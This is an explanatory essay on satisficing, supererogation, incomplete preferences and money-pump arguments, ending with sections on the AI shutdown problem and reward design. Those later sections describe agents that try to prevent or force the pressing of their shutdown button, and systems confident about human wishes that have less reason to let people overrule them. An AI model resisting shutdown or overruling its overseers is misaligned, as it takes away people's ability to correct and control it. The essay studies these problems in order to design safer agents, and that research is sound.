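In the cases so far, the person who settles for less is the one who loses by it. In moral cases someone else may lose, and Ben Bradley used such cases to attack satisficing in 2006. Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its results are good enough. Suppose the threshold is 7. If you do nothing, a village will receive some money and end up at 10. You could instead press a button that sends the money into the sea, which would leave the village at 7 and gain you nothing. On the simplest form of the view, pressing the button is permissible because 7 meets the threshold.

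A comparative standard has the same problem in principle. If an outcome only has to come within one unit of the best, you may not press this button, but you may press one that destroys a single unit. Any rule that permits a worse outcome just because it is good enough also permits someone to bring it about when a better one would otherwise have happened.

Jason Rogers tried to repair the theory in 2010. On his principle, a permissible act must reach the threshold and leave things at least as good as they were before, and any better alternative must either require a significant sacrifice from the agent or bring no appreciable gain. If no act qualifies, the agent has to maximise. The principle forbids pressing the button, since doing nothing would have been better and would have required no sacrifice.

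Lazar, in *Accommodating Options*, objects that the repaired principle forbids too much. If I could go on holiday to Fiji or Belgium and would enjoy Fiji appreciably more, choosing Belgium would be morally wrong, though it is at worst silly. It would also be wrong to give up Fiji and pay for your trip to Belgium instead, if you would enjoy your trip appreciably less than I would have enjoyed mine. And if every option fell below the threshold, I would have to give up my life to save one person who would be very slightly better off than I would be. Lazar also raises the familiar objection that the threshold is arbitrary.

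In *Willpower Satisficing*, Richard Yetter Chappell limits the effort that morality can demand, instead of setting an amount of good that counts as enough. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that would take no more willpower than a ceiling X or than the act itself takes, whichever is higher. Suppose that X is 4 and that four acts are available.

| Act | Willpower | Good done | Verdict |
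|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0 | 5 | forbidden |
| Give a little | 3 | 8 | permissible |
| Give a lot to a mediocre charity | 9 | 9 | forbidden |
| Give a lot to an excellent charity | 9 | 10 | permissible |

Giving nothing is wrong because giving a little does more good and takes no more effort than morality can demand. Giving a lot to the excellent charity takes more effort than that, so it is admirable but optional. Anyone who does make that effort has to use it well, so giving a lot to the mediocre charity is wrong. Pressing the button is also wrong, because leaving it alone does more good and takes no willpower.

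Chappell measures the burden by willpower because he thinks the agent's loss is the wrong measure. In one of his cases, you could donate a large part of your savings to effective charities, something you have never considered doing. In another, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, have half got used to the idea in your dreams, and need only refrain from cancelling it. You would lose the same amount of money in both cases, but Chappell thinks morality is much more demanding in the first. He also ties the ceiling to blame, setting it at the effort a given person would have to be willing to make to show adequate concern for others. A selfish person therefore has a higher ceiling than a kind one, and cannot use selfishness as an excuse.

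Some of the theory's verdicts are hard to accept. Chappell describes a man who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his attachments, so that he could save five strangers instead of his best friend without any inner struggle. Chappell concludes that the man must save the strangers, even though he will be devastated for life once the pill wears off. The objection Chappell considers most serious is that the theory seems to forbid training for a marathon, because the willpower it takes could nearly always have done more good elsewhere. He replies that never putting effort into anything but morality would also take enormous willpower. If someone would find such a life easy, he accepts that they should lead it.

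The problem is harder when refraining from harm takes effort. Chappell says that malice is incompatible with adequate concern, so the ceiling on required effort rises to cover the effort of resisting. But he allows someone struggling not to spoil a child's game to give in if that is the only way to find the willpower for a far more valuable last-minute donation. Slater argues against Chappell's theory in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, and later returned to effort-based standards in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023). *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes dropping both kinds of threshold and requiring a high enough ratio of good done to burden borne.

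Bradley's objection seems decisive against a theory that considers only how much good results. Rogers and Chappell avoid it by adding a second quantity, the burden that the better act would have placed on the agent. In Tucker's terms, their agents resemble Mary, who gives up some good because of a burden, rather than Suzy, who simply has enough.

### Whether choice and morality differ

One response is to give up satisficing as a theory of rational choice but keep it in ethics. Dreier (2004) defends this view in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, where he says that none of the usual examples of rational satisficing has ever struck him as one. In one example, Hannah is selling her house and decides to accept the first bid above $200,000 because she can't wait indefinitely, but a maximiser could do the same for the same reason.

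His main argument comes from the foundations of decision theory, where an option has a higher utility for an agent because the agent prefers it. Byron illustrates the difficulty with two bottles of wine in the introduction to *Satisficing and Maximizing*. I prefer Zinfandel to Shiraz right now, all things considered. Slote would say that I may still choose the Shiraz if it is satisfactory. But if my preference already includes all my reasons, including any wish for a change or for moderation, it is hard to see why I would choose the Shiraz. If I do choose it, the natural conclusion is that I preferred it after all. If I would be happy with either, I am indifferent between them, and this is just another tie.

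If "better" means what the agent prefers overall, Dreier is right that rational satisficing barely makes sense. If it means more of something we can measure separately, such as money or health, an agent can certainly choose less of it, but Pettit will ask why. The margin rule offers a partial way out. Its permissions do not behave like ties on any scale, so an agent who lets small differences pass is not simply indifferent. Byron also suggests thinking of rationality as a set of duties that we can meet without doing what we most prefer. He leaves the details open, and the proposal still needs an account of where those duties come from.

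Dreier thinks ethics avoids the problem because it contains two points of view. As Couto reports his argument, we can judge an act as a saint would or as a merely dutiful person would, and an act can be best from the saint's point of view without being a duty. Rationality has no such division, since it consists in responding to whatever reasons one has.

### Acts beyond duty

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it goes beyond what duty demands. The modern discussion began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay *Saints and Heroes*. Urmson argued that moral theories sorted acts into duties, permissible acts of no moral worth, and wrongs, and so had no category for the act of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Nobody could have ordered the soldier to do it or would have blamed him for not doing it, yet his act was better than anything duty required.

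Douglas Portmore uses two rankings to explain why the morally better act can be optional. One ranks acts by the moral reasons for them, and the other by all the agent's reasons, including self-interest. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both rankings. Suppose that giving a kidney to a stranger scores 10 morally and 6 overall, declining scores 4 and 7, and promising the kidney and then breaking the promise scores 0 and 5. Giving is permissible because nothing beats it morally. Declining is permissible because the only morally better act is worse overall. Breaking the promise is wrong because declining beats it on both rankings.

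Portmore's view handles Lazar's holidays better than Rogers's principle does. Paying for your trip to Belgium is worse overall than going to Fiji myself. But on Portmore's view my own enjoyment gives me no moral reason to go to Fiji, so going is not morally better, and I may make the sacrifice.

Lazar replies that an agent's own interests do sometimes matter morally. Suppose we find a windfall that would give me 100 units of happiness or you 10, and neither of us has a prior claim to it. It seems morally best that I have it. If my interests carry no moral weight for me, Portmore has to say that leaving it to you would be morally better and that I am merely allowed to be selfish. He could add a separate moral reason to put windfalls where they do most good, but Lazar doubts that such a reason can be kept apart from my interest in having the windfall. Chappell's objection is more basic. He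 takes consequentialism to be a theory of everything an agent has reason to do, and says that without a deep division between moral and other reasons, there are not two rankings to compare.

Joshua Gert instead separates two things a reason can do. As Tucker explains the distinction, a reason has requiring strength if it would be wrong or irrational to ignore it when nothing opposes it. It has justifying strength if it can make an act acceptable. The two usually go together. The pain of an operation, for instance, requires you to avoid the operation unless something outweighs the pain, such as the chance to save your life. But Gert argues that a reason can justify more than it requires. The soldier's own survival easily justifies staying away from the grenade without requiring him to. Portmore also holds that self-interest can make an act morally permissible but cannot make it a moral duty.

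### Whether one value can do the same work

The distinction also exposes a gap in Pettit's reply to Slote. Pettit assumes that if one option is better, the agent has some reason to choose it, and Tucker accepts that. Pettit also assumes that the agent may pass over such a reason only if something else opposes it. Tucker rejects this second assumption, because an agent may freely pass over a reason that justifies choosing an option without requiring it. Shelly Kagan wrote that such a reason was hard to imagine, but Tucker thinks Kagan was reporting puzzlement, not giving an argument.

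Tucker then proposes a principle that needs no second value. The fact that one option is better than another justifies switching to the better one. It also requires switching if the worse option is not good enough, but not otherwise. For the purposes of the argument, he counts an option as good enough if the agent flourishes under it.

On a single menu, this allows the same options as a fixed threshold, and so the same options as maximising a capped value. The views differ when something else is at stake. Suppose you are already flourishing and have promised to help a friend move house on the day of a concert you would love. If benefits above the threshold counted for nothing, they could never excuse breaking even a trivial promise. On Tucker's view, a large enough benefit could excuse breaking the promise, though it would never oblige you to go to the concert. The same value can both justify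 and require an act, but above the threshold only its justifying weight keeps growing, so the ranking of options there still matters.

Tucker uses the same idea against the complaint that a satisficer has no reason for taking less. If the choice is between 9,000,000 and 9,000,001 units of well-being, the 9,000,000 units are an excellent reason to choose the smaller amount. They are also a reason to choose the larger amount, which contains them, but Tucker sees nothing strange in that. If you could give 50 units to either Joe or Jack, and only the total mattered, the same reason would justify either choice.

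This works better for choices about one's own life than for Bradley's button. It shows that there is a reason to choose an outcome of 7, but not a reason to choose 7 over 10, which is what the villagers would want to hear. Tenenbaum's seller is also still a problem. If she will flourish on $150,000, Tucker's principle lets her accept it even when she also has an offer of $160,000. Anyone who finds that absurd has a counterexample, and Tucker does not claim to have a positive case that would change their mind. He concludes only that the main objections fail and that the debate is at a stalemate. Van Roojen, in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, thinks that a proper defence needs reasons that do not consist in maximising value of any sort.

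A cut-off on how much good an act does cannot capture some moral permissions. In a case that Joe Horton published in 2017, you can save one person from a collapsing building or save two, and either rescue will crush your arms. You may stay outside, since the sacrifice is too much to demand. But if you go in, it seems wrong to save only one when saving both would do you no further harm. A cut-off on the number of lives saved cannot give this result, because any cut-off that permits saving nobody also permits saving one. Chappell's table has the same pattern, since it permits a gift that does 8 units of good and forbids one that does 9. We could invent a scale on which saving nobody ranks above saving one person, but it would not measure how much good each act does.

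## Exploitation arguments: options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Once every option has a number, any two options compare: one number is higher or they are equal. Economists call the assumption that an agent can always make such a comparison completeness. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Preferences are complete if, for every pair of options,

x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

If an agent ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as x, it is indifferent between them. If only the first is true, it prefers x, written x ≻ y. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, then for some pairs it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Such options are incomparable (many philosophers say "incommensurable"), meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

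In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought it was false of real people and hard to accept as an ideal. The philosopher Joseph Raz held a related view that reasons usually make several options eligible and leave the agent to choose among them, and only sometimes require a particular one.

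A classic case is Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still find neither option better. A minority of philosophers think that there is always a right answer, but that we sometimes cannot know it.

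### The small-improvement test

Someone who prefers neither of two options could consider them equally good or incomparable. Philosophers test which by slightly improving one option. Let A be a week in Lisbon, B a week in Barcelona, and A+ the same week in Lisbon for 10 euros less. A tourist prefers A+ to A and has no preference between A and B. If the tourist considered A and B equally good, they would have to prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than A. A tourist who still has no preference between A+ and B therefore finds A and B incomparable.

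Suppose Barcelona scores five points higher than Lisbon on architecture but costs 150 euros more, and the tourist values a point of architecture at somewhere between 20 and 40 euros, with no exact figure in mind. Barcelona's net advantage then ranges from −50 to +50 euros. Taking 10 euros off the Lisbon trip shifts the range to between −60 and +40, so neither city is better at every rate the tourist accepts. Taking 60 euros off shifts it to between −110 and −10, which makes Lisbon better at every such rate. Two options can therefore remain incomparable after a small improvement to one of them, but a large enough improvement makes that option better.

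Exact ties are rare when values vary continuously, and the smallest change breaks them, but incomparability can be common. An agent might judge options on two separate scales, with no exchange rate between them, and prefer one option to another only if it is better on both. If the scores are independent and continuous, a random pair of options is incomparable half the time. With n scales the probability is 1 − 2^(1−n), or about 94% for five. Such an agent would find far too many things incomparable, but the calculation shows that options can be permissible without being required even when their values don't exactly match.

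### Optimal and maximal options

People often have to choose before they have finished comparing their options, as Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out. Sen's theory therefore separates two standards that coincide when preferences are complete. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of teaching slides, gives the definitions for a menu M:

- An option x in M is optimal if x ≽ y for every y in M.
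- An option x in M is maximal if there is no y in M with y ≻ x.

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if it is not worse than any other. On the menu {A, B}, both trips are maximal but neither is optimal. On {A, A+, B}, A+ and B are maximal and nothing is optimal. An agent that insisted on an optimal option could not choose from either menu. A finite menu always has a maximal option as long as the agent's strict preferences never form a cycle.

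An agent that accepts every maximal option has some options that are permissible but not required. It is not a satisficer, though, since it never takes A when the better option A+ is available. Michael Slote wanted to permit agents to turn down a better option, but incomplete preferences only make it permissible to take either of two options when neither is better.

### Why no single value describes these choices

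Even if incomparable options are treated as tied, ties cannot mean equal value on a single scale, because A+ would tie with B, and B with A, yet A+ is better than A. The margin rule produced the same pattern, and such a rule can reproduce the tourist's choices among these three trips, for example with values of 1.2 for A+, 0.6 for B and 0 for A, and a margin of 1.

The match breaks down once we add B+, the Barcelona trip for 10 euros less.

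| Menu | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+, B | A |
| A, B, B+ | A, B+ | B |

The tourist accepts B and rejects A in the first row, and does the opposite in the second. A rule that accepts the options above a cut-off could explain the first row only if B had a higher value than A, and the second only if B had a lower value, even if the cut-off changed from menu to menu. So an agent with preferences like these neither maximises a single value nor satisfices on one.

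Several values together do describe the tourist, one for each acceptable exchange rate. One trip is better than another if it scores higher at every rate. At 20 euros per point, A+ is the best trip on the first menu, and at 40 euros per point, B is, but the tourist's rule does not specify which rate to use.

### How two swaps can leave an agent worse off

The main argument against incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the tourist holds a ticket for A+ and knows which swaps the trader will offer.

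1. The trader offers B in exchange for A+. The tourist does not prefer A+ to B, so the swap is permissible.
2. The trader then offers A in exchange for B. The tourist does not prefer B to A, so this swap is permissible too.
3. If the tourist makes both swaps, the result is A, which the tourist regards as worse than A+.

Someone who decided each swap by tossing a coin would end up with A a quarter of the time. If the tourist would also pay a few euros to turn A back into A+, the trader could collect the money and start again, which is why philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. A maximiser is safe from it because it never accepts a swap that lowers the value of what it holds.

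This pump works only if the agent happens to choose badly, because the tourist's preferences permit the losing swaps without requiring them. An agent that preferred P to Q, Q to R and R to P would be worse off, because its preferences would require it to keep swapping. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent with incomplete preferences can be unexploitable as long as those preferences contain no such cycle, but being opportunistic is harder.

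A tourist who refuses every swap between incomparable trips is safe from this trader, but can still lose out when a trader offers the swaps in the opposite order. Suppose the tourist starts with A, and the trader offers B for A and then A+ for B. If the tourist refuses the first swap, they keep A and miss a sure improvement to A+.

### Remembering what has been turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different rule, that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, after giving up A+ for B, the tourist must refuse A. The tourist loses nothing by their own standards in refusing, since A is no better than B.

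The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent can see which choices lie ahead. Suppose the rule excludes x because x is worse than some y that the agent turned down earlier. Anything worse than x is also worse than y, so the rule excludes that too and cannot make the agent choose something worse than x instead. An agent that plans ahead also won't enter a situation in which every option is worse than something it gave up to get there.

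Thornley adds a rule about the future, Caprice, to deal with the trader who works in the opposite direction. If one available sequence of trades is at least as good as another by each of the agent's values, and better by at least one, the agent must not follow the worse sequence. A tourist who can see that B leads to A+ will therefore not settle for A.

Petersen turns this idea into a general theorem. At each step, the agent identifies the plans that are acceptable from its current position, then discards any that were strictly worse than another of these plans at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic even when chance affects the outcomes. The proof assumes only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. Some agents that plan by working backwards from the end need to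 remember earlier steps in this way, because avoiding inferior options at each step does not guarantee that they will be opportunistic.

The drawback is that what the agent may do depends on its past. A tourist who started with B may swap it for A, but one who got B by giving up A+ may not. They face the same menu, {A, B}, but have different choice sets, so a rule based only on the menu cannot describe them. An agent that lost its record of earlier choices would again be vulnerable to exploitation. Many decision theorists would count this dependence as a fault, because they think a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead. But the agent has a reason to care about its past here, since taking A would complete a plan that it considers worse than keeping A+.

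### Whether the permissions wear away

Each time the rule makes an agent refuse a swap it could otherwise have made, the refusal seems to fill in a missing preference. After enough choices, the agent might behave exactly like a maximiser. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. All the acceptable plans were open at the start, and following one does not show that the agent prefers it. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it prefers hay to water.

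If the agent comes across outcomes it had never considered, its past choices can remove some of its permissions, but Petersen proves a limit to this loss. If outcomes fall into groups, with every pair inside a group comparable and no pair from different groups comparable, the agent may always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. For example, if no Lisbon trip were comparable with any Barcelona trip, the best of each would always remain permissible. Real cases may not divide this way. A 60-euro discount was enough to make Lisbon better than Barcelona, so the guarantee does not apply to the tourist's case.

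The researcher John Wentworth objected that this account moves all the trammelling to the start, since the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. He argued that safety depends on how the agent behaves after choosing, not on what was permissible beforehand. Petersen answered that the same agent could pick differently if offered the same options again, which it could not do if it had acquired a strict preference. Both points seem right, as Petersen's result concerns what the rule allows and Wentworth's objection concerns what an agent will do once it has settled on a plan.

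### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has something to gain by completing them. Wentworth had earlier published the opposite view, and credits Nate Soares with changing his mind. The argument treats the agent as a committee of two people who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer it. These are their values for three of the toppings:

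| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Suppose that half the time they will have mushroom and a chance to swap it for anchovy, and half the time they will have anchovy and a chance to swap it for pepperoni. With their vetoes in place, Lorell gets 2 on average and Wentworth 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up these two vetoes, Lorell gets 2.5 and Wentworth 2. They still end up with anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

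If one kind of offer is more common than the other, giving up both vetoes outright could leave one veto holder worse off. The veto holders can avoid this by giving up each veto with a probability that keeps the overall chance of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an improvement is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare either with a third. They also show that preferences without this pattern fit a single utility function. If so, incomplete preferences like the tourist's are unstable, because the agent has a reason to bind itself by contract or modify itself until it maximises one value.

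Wentworth and Lorell note several gaps in their own argument. Their committee plans ahead when it signs the contract but ignores the future when it trades. Its members must also agree about which offers are likely. If some swap never comes up, completing the preferences may gain nothing.

Thornley replied that the argument works only against a short-sighted agent. An agent that follows Caprice and foresees the swap to pepperoni will already accept anchovy on the way, so it doesn't need a contract. If the agent doesn't foresee the swap, it won't know what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer or a training process might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences for it, but Thornley pointed out that a designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences can aim for those instead.

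He also denied that completing the preferences always helps. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, an agent that chooses A misses A+, and in the other, an agent that chooses B misses B+. If it chooses A with probability p, the chance of a missed gain is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Committing to either option beforehand changes nothing.

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades will come up, even when they think ahead. Thornley's examples rely on small, fully known decision trees, in which most possible trades have no chance of occurring. Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertainty. If B has a 50% chance of leading to an offer of A+, and the agent would accept that offer with probability p, then choosing B amounts to a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with A, and whichever it chooses,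 it does not knowingly take something worse.

That seems to answer the charge that incomplete preferences lead to certain losses, but it does not show that an agent would keep them. Wentworth noticed that the agent in Thornley's examples is indifferent to completing its preferences, and Thornley agreed that this was an unsolved problem. An indifferent agent might become a maximiser for some minor reason, such as saving the effort of remembering what it has turned down.

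### The dispute over coherence theorems

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety have appealed to "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that an agent risks ending up worse off than it needed to be unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. The writers concluded that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, since capable systems would not throw away things they value.

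Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It is not about losses or exploitation. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, does concern strategies that do worse than some alternative, but it also assumes complete preferences. Theorems about bets that guarantee a loss restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

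Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one for each of the four axioms. But his argument for completeness assumes that the agent won't follow a rule like Thornley's, and his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

Thornley is right about what the theorems literally establish. His opponents can fairly answer that what the theorems are called matters less than the prediction that agents will be maximisers. A theorem and a good argument for its axioms would together give a reason to expect them, and *Why Not Subagents?* is an attempt to supply the missing argument for the completeness axiom. Whether it succeeds depends on how agents acquire and change their preferences, which no theorem about consistent choice can settle. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales examines the inference from avoiding exploitation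 to maximising expected utility and recommends using several kinds of model for advanced AI.

Even a proof that capable agents maximise expected utility would show less than people sometimes assume. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions and on everything that happened along the way, not only on the resources the agent ends up with.

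### A further cost when outcomes are uncertain

Giving up completeness also causes trouble for Independence, another of the four axioms. Independence requires that an agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a gamble on f to the same gamble with g in its place. Lederman describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no fixed exchange rate between them. The consumer has no preference between the status quo and gaining four apples while losing two oranges. The same is true of gaining four oranges while losing two apples.

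Suppose a coin toss decides between these two trades. On average, the toss brings one extra apple and one extra orange, which the consumer would definitely prefer to the status quo. But the consumer prefers neither possible result to the status quo. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second, so the consumer may not prefer the coin toss.

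An agent with complete preferences can satisfy both principles. Lederman proves that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, and a few other natural conditions hold, the agent has to give up one of them. He gives up Independence and shows that a consistent theory remains. The pizza contract does not depend on this decision, since it only moves probability from mushroom to a topping that both people prefer.

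### Incomplete preferences in AI design

Thornley became interested in incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. Under a set of standard assumptions, he proved that an agent will try to prevent the pressing of its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. If it prefers what follows a press, it will try to press the button. An exact tie would avoid both, but any small change in its prospects would break the tie. Thornley therefore proposed agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that a better use of extra time gives them no reason to seek more of it. (Researchers have since trained simulated agents to lack preferences of this kind.)

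Wentworth, in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), distinguishes two meanings of "no preference". An agent may choose arbitrarily between two outcomes, or it may refuse to trade either for the other. An agent that chose arbitrarily whether someone would press its shutdown button would be no use for safety. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to rule this out. Thornley went further in the discussion of Wentworth's piece, saying that his agent already strictly prefers not resisting shutdown to resisting it. Trammelling can turn a missing preference into a strict one, but it cannot reverse an existing strict preference.

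The insensitivity that makes this proposal attractive can also lead an agent to forgo large rewards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a simulated agent that collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that extends the run. An ordinary learner presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. An agent with no preference between runs of different lengths, trained to choose evenly between them, presses it only half the time. It would still do so if the longer run offered a thousand coins, so there is no limit to how much reward it can forgo. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax. He also doubts that such a drastic measure is necessary, because an agent that cares what people want could take a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm.

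The loss follows from the designers' aim. If enough coins could make the agent prefer the longer run, enough coins could also give it a reason to avoid shutdown. The tourist's incompleteness, which disappears when the discount is large enough, would lead to smaller losses but would offer no protection when the stakes were high.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use incomplete preferences differently, to describe people. Developers who train language models on human judgements usually make each person pick the better of two answers. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to a system that assumes complete preferences. This matters for safety because, in the model they use, a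 system that is confident about what people want and believes they are irrational has less reason to let them overrule it.

For shutdown itself, they give obedience to a shutdown instruction lexical priority instead of relying on incomparability. The system compares options on obedience first, and considers how well they serve the task only when they tie on obedience. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, so enough small gains can always outweigh a large loss. Under lexical priority, no amount of task value can make it permissible to evade shutdown. This addresses Sarma's worry that an agent with a single score can always trade a boundary away, but only by giving up the single score. Another drawback is that, when outcomes are uncertain, a system that ranked lotteries this way would sacrifice any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in its chance of disobeying.

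Wang doubts that AI agents built as optimisers can recognise incomparable options. Many combine their objectives into a weighted sum, as a self-driving car's planner does with safety, comfort and progress. When two options are compared by their sums, either one is better or they are equally good. Other agents list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives. Such a list cannot separate incomparable options from equally good ones, or even from options where one is plainly better. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on the list, because only the second provides cake.

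A range of acceptable weights, like the tourist's exchange rates, would handle the cake example, since prevention would be better at every weight in any sensible range. But someone would still have to choose the range, and it wouldn't solve Wang's second problem. People often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they come to prefer one option, without learning any new facts. An AI agent would have to change its own objectives to do the same, and Wang thinks it is unclear whether we should want to allow that.

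## Proofs about sequences of choices: rewards and sets of allowed actions

Most learning agents make many choices in a row, and their designers guide them with a reward for each step. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A maximiser ranks policies by the total discounted reward it expects from each. A designer who wants to leave such an agent some freedom could look for rewards that mark several policies as acceptable and the rest as unacceptable. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when such rewards exist.

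They gave two definitions of success. Both compare policies that specify one action for each state by their values from the agent's starting state.

- Under the tie definition, all the acceptable policies share the highest value and every other policy has a lower one.
- Under the near-best definition, every acceptable policy is within some distance ε of the highest value and is worth more than every unacceptable policy.

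A tie is the special case in which ε is 0.

### One tablet a day

Their simplest example has two states and two actions. A patient must take exactly one tablet a day, either in the morning or in the evening. The states are morning and evening, and they alternate whatever the patient does. Action 1 is taking a tablet and action 2 is skipping it, so the acceptable policies are "1 then 2" and "2 then 1".

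No Markov reward makes exactly those two policies best. Let m₁ be the total discounted reward from all the mornings if the patient always takes a tablet then, and m₂ the total if the patient always skips it. Let e₁ and e₂ be the same totals for the evenings. The value of a policy is its morning total plus its evening total:

V(1,1) = m₁ + e₁
V(1,2) = m₁ + e₂
V(2,1) = m₂ + e₁
V(2,2) = m₂ + e₂

It follows that

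V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2),

because each side contains all four totals once. If the two acceptable policies tie for the best value V*, the left side is 2V*. Neither policy on the right can be worth more than V*, so both must be worth exactly V*, and all four policies tie. The near-best definition fails as well, since both policies on the left would have to be worth more than both policies on the right.

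The regular alternation keeps the sums simple, but Abel and colleagues show that no reward works for this example under any transition rule or discount factor. An agent can get from any acceptable policy to a best one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering the value, so every policy along the way must also be acceptable. But "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" differ in both states, and any such route between them passes through an unacceptable policy. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

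The reward for an evening tablet can't depend on what the patient did that morning. If the state recorded whether the patient had already taken a tablet, the designer could reward the right evening action in each case, and the two routines could tie. But the designer would have to know in advance what the agent will need to remember. The reward could instead depend on the agent's whole history, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly that Abel and colleagues doubt whether an agent could learn from it.

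### What the near-best definition can express

Now suppose that a second tablet does no harm, so that the only unacceptable policy is to skip both. The tie definition still fails, because if V(1,1), V(1,2) and V(2,1) are equal, the equation above makes V(2,2) equal to them too. The near-best definition succeeds with a reward of 1 for each tablet. With a discount factor of 0.9 from each half-day to the next, the values are:

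| Morning, evening | Value | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| take, take | 10 | yes |
| take, skip | 5.26 | yes |
| skip, take | 4.74 | yes |
| skip, skip | 0 | no |

A maximiser with this reward must still take two tablets a day. The ranking puts the acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, but the agent would need a different choice rule to choose the second- or third-ranked policy. Only the tie definition makes several policies permissible for a maximiser.

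Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Noticeably more sets had one under the near-best definition than under the tie definition, and fewer did when the acceptable policies had less in common.

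The result of Harwood and colleagues on unique optimal policies implies that ties also depend on the exact details of the environment. A designer who makes two policies tie in a simulator should therefore expect one to score higher than the other in a slightly different world. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a reward may exist for each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

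They also tested a reward of this kind on a learning agent. The test used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor that sometimes made the agent slip, and they designed the reward so that two very cautious policies tied for best. A standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of them. The reward permitted both, but an agent that has learned a single policy follows only that one.

### Several rewards and thresholds

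Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the tablet problem with two rewards and a minimum discounted total for each. Skipping a tablet earns +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and taking one earns 0 on both. The first total must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted number of skipped tablets must lie between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two acceptable routines give discounted numbers of 4.74 and 5.26. Never skipping gives 0 and always skipping gives 10, so both fail.

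Miura proves that this method can pick out any set of policies that name one action for each state, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy lead to the same pattern of states and actions. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, since each reward can rule out one of them.

The agent that Miura describes only has to meet the minimums, so it is no longer a maximiser. The minimums apply to averages, which leaves a loophole for policies that choose at random. A patient who tossed a coin every morning and evening to decide whether to take a tablet would skip half the tablets and score 5 on average, well within the limits, but would take two tablets or none on half of all days.

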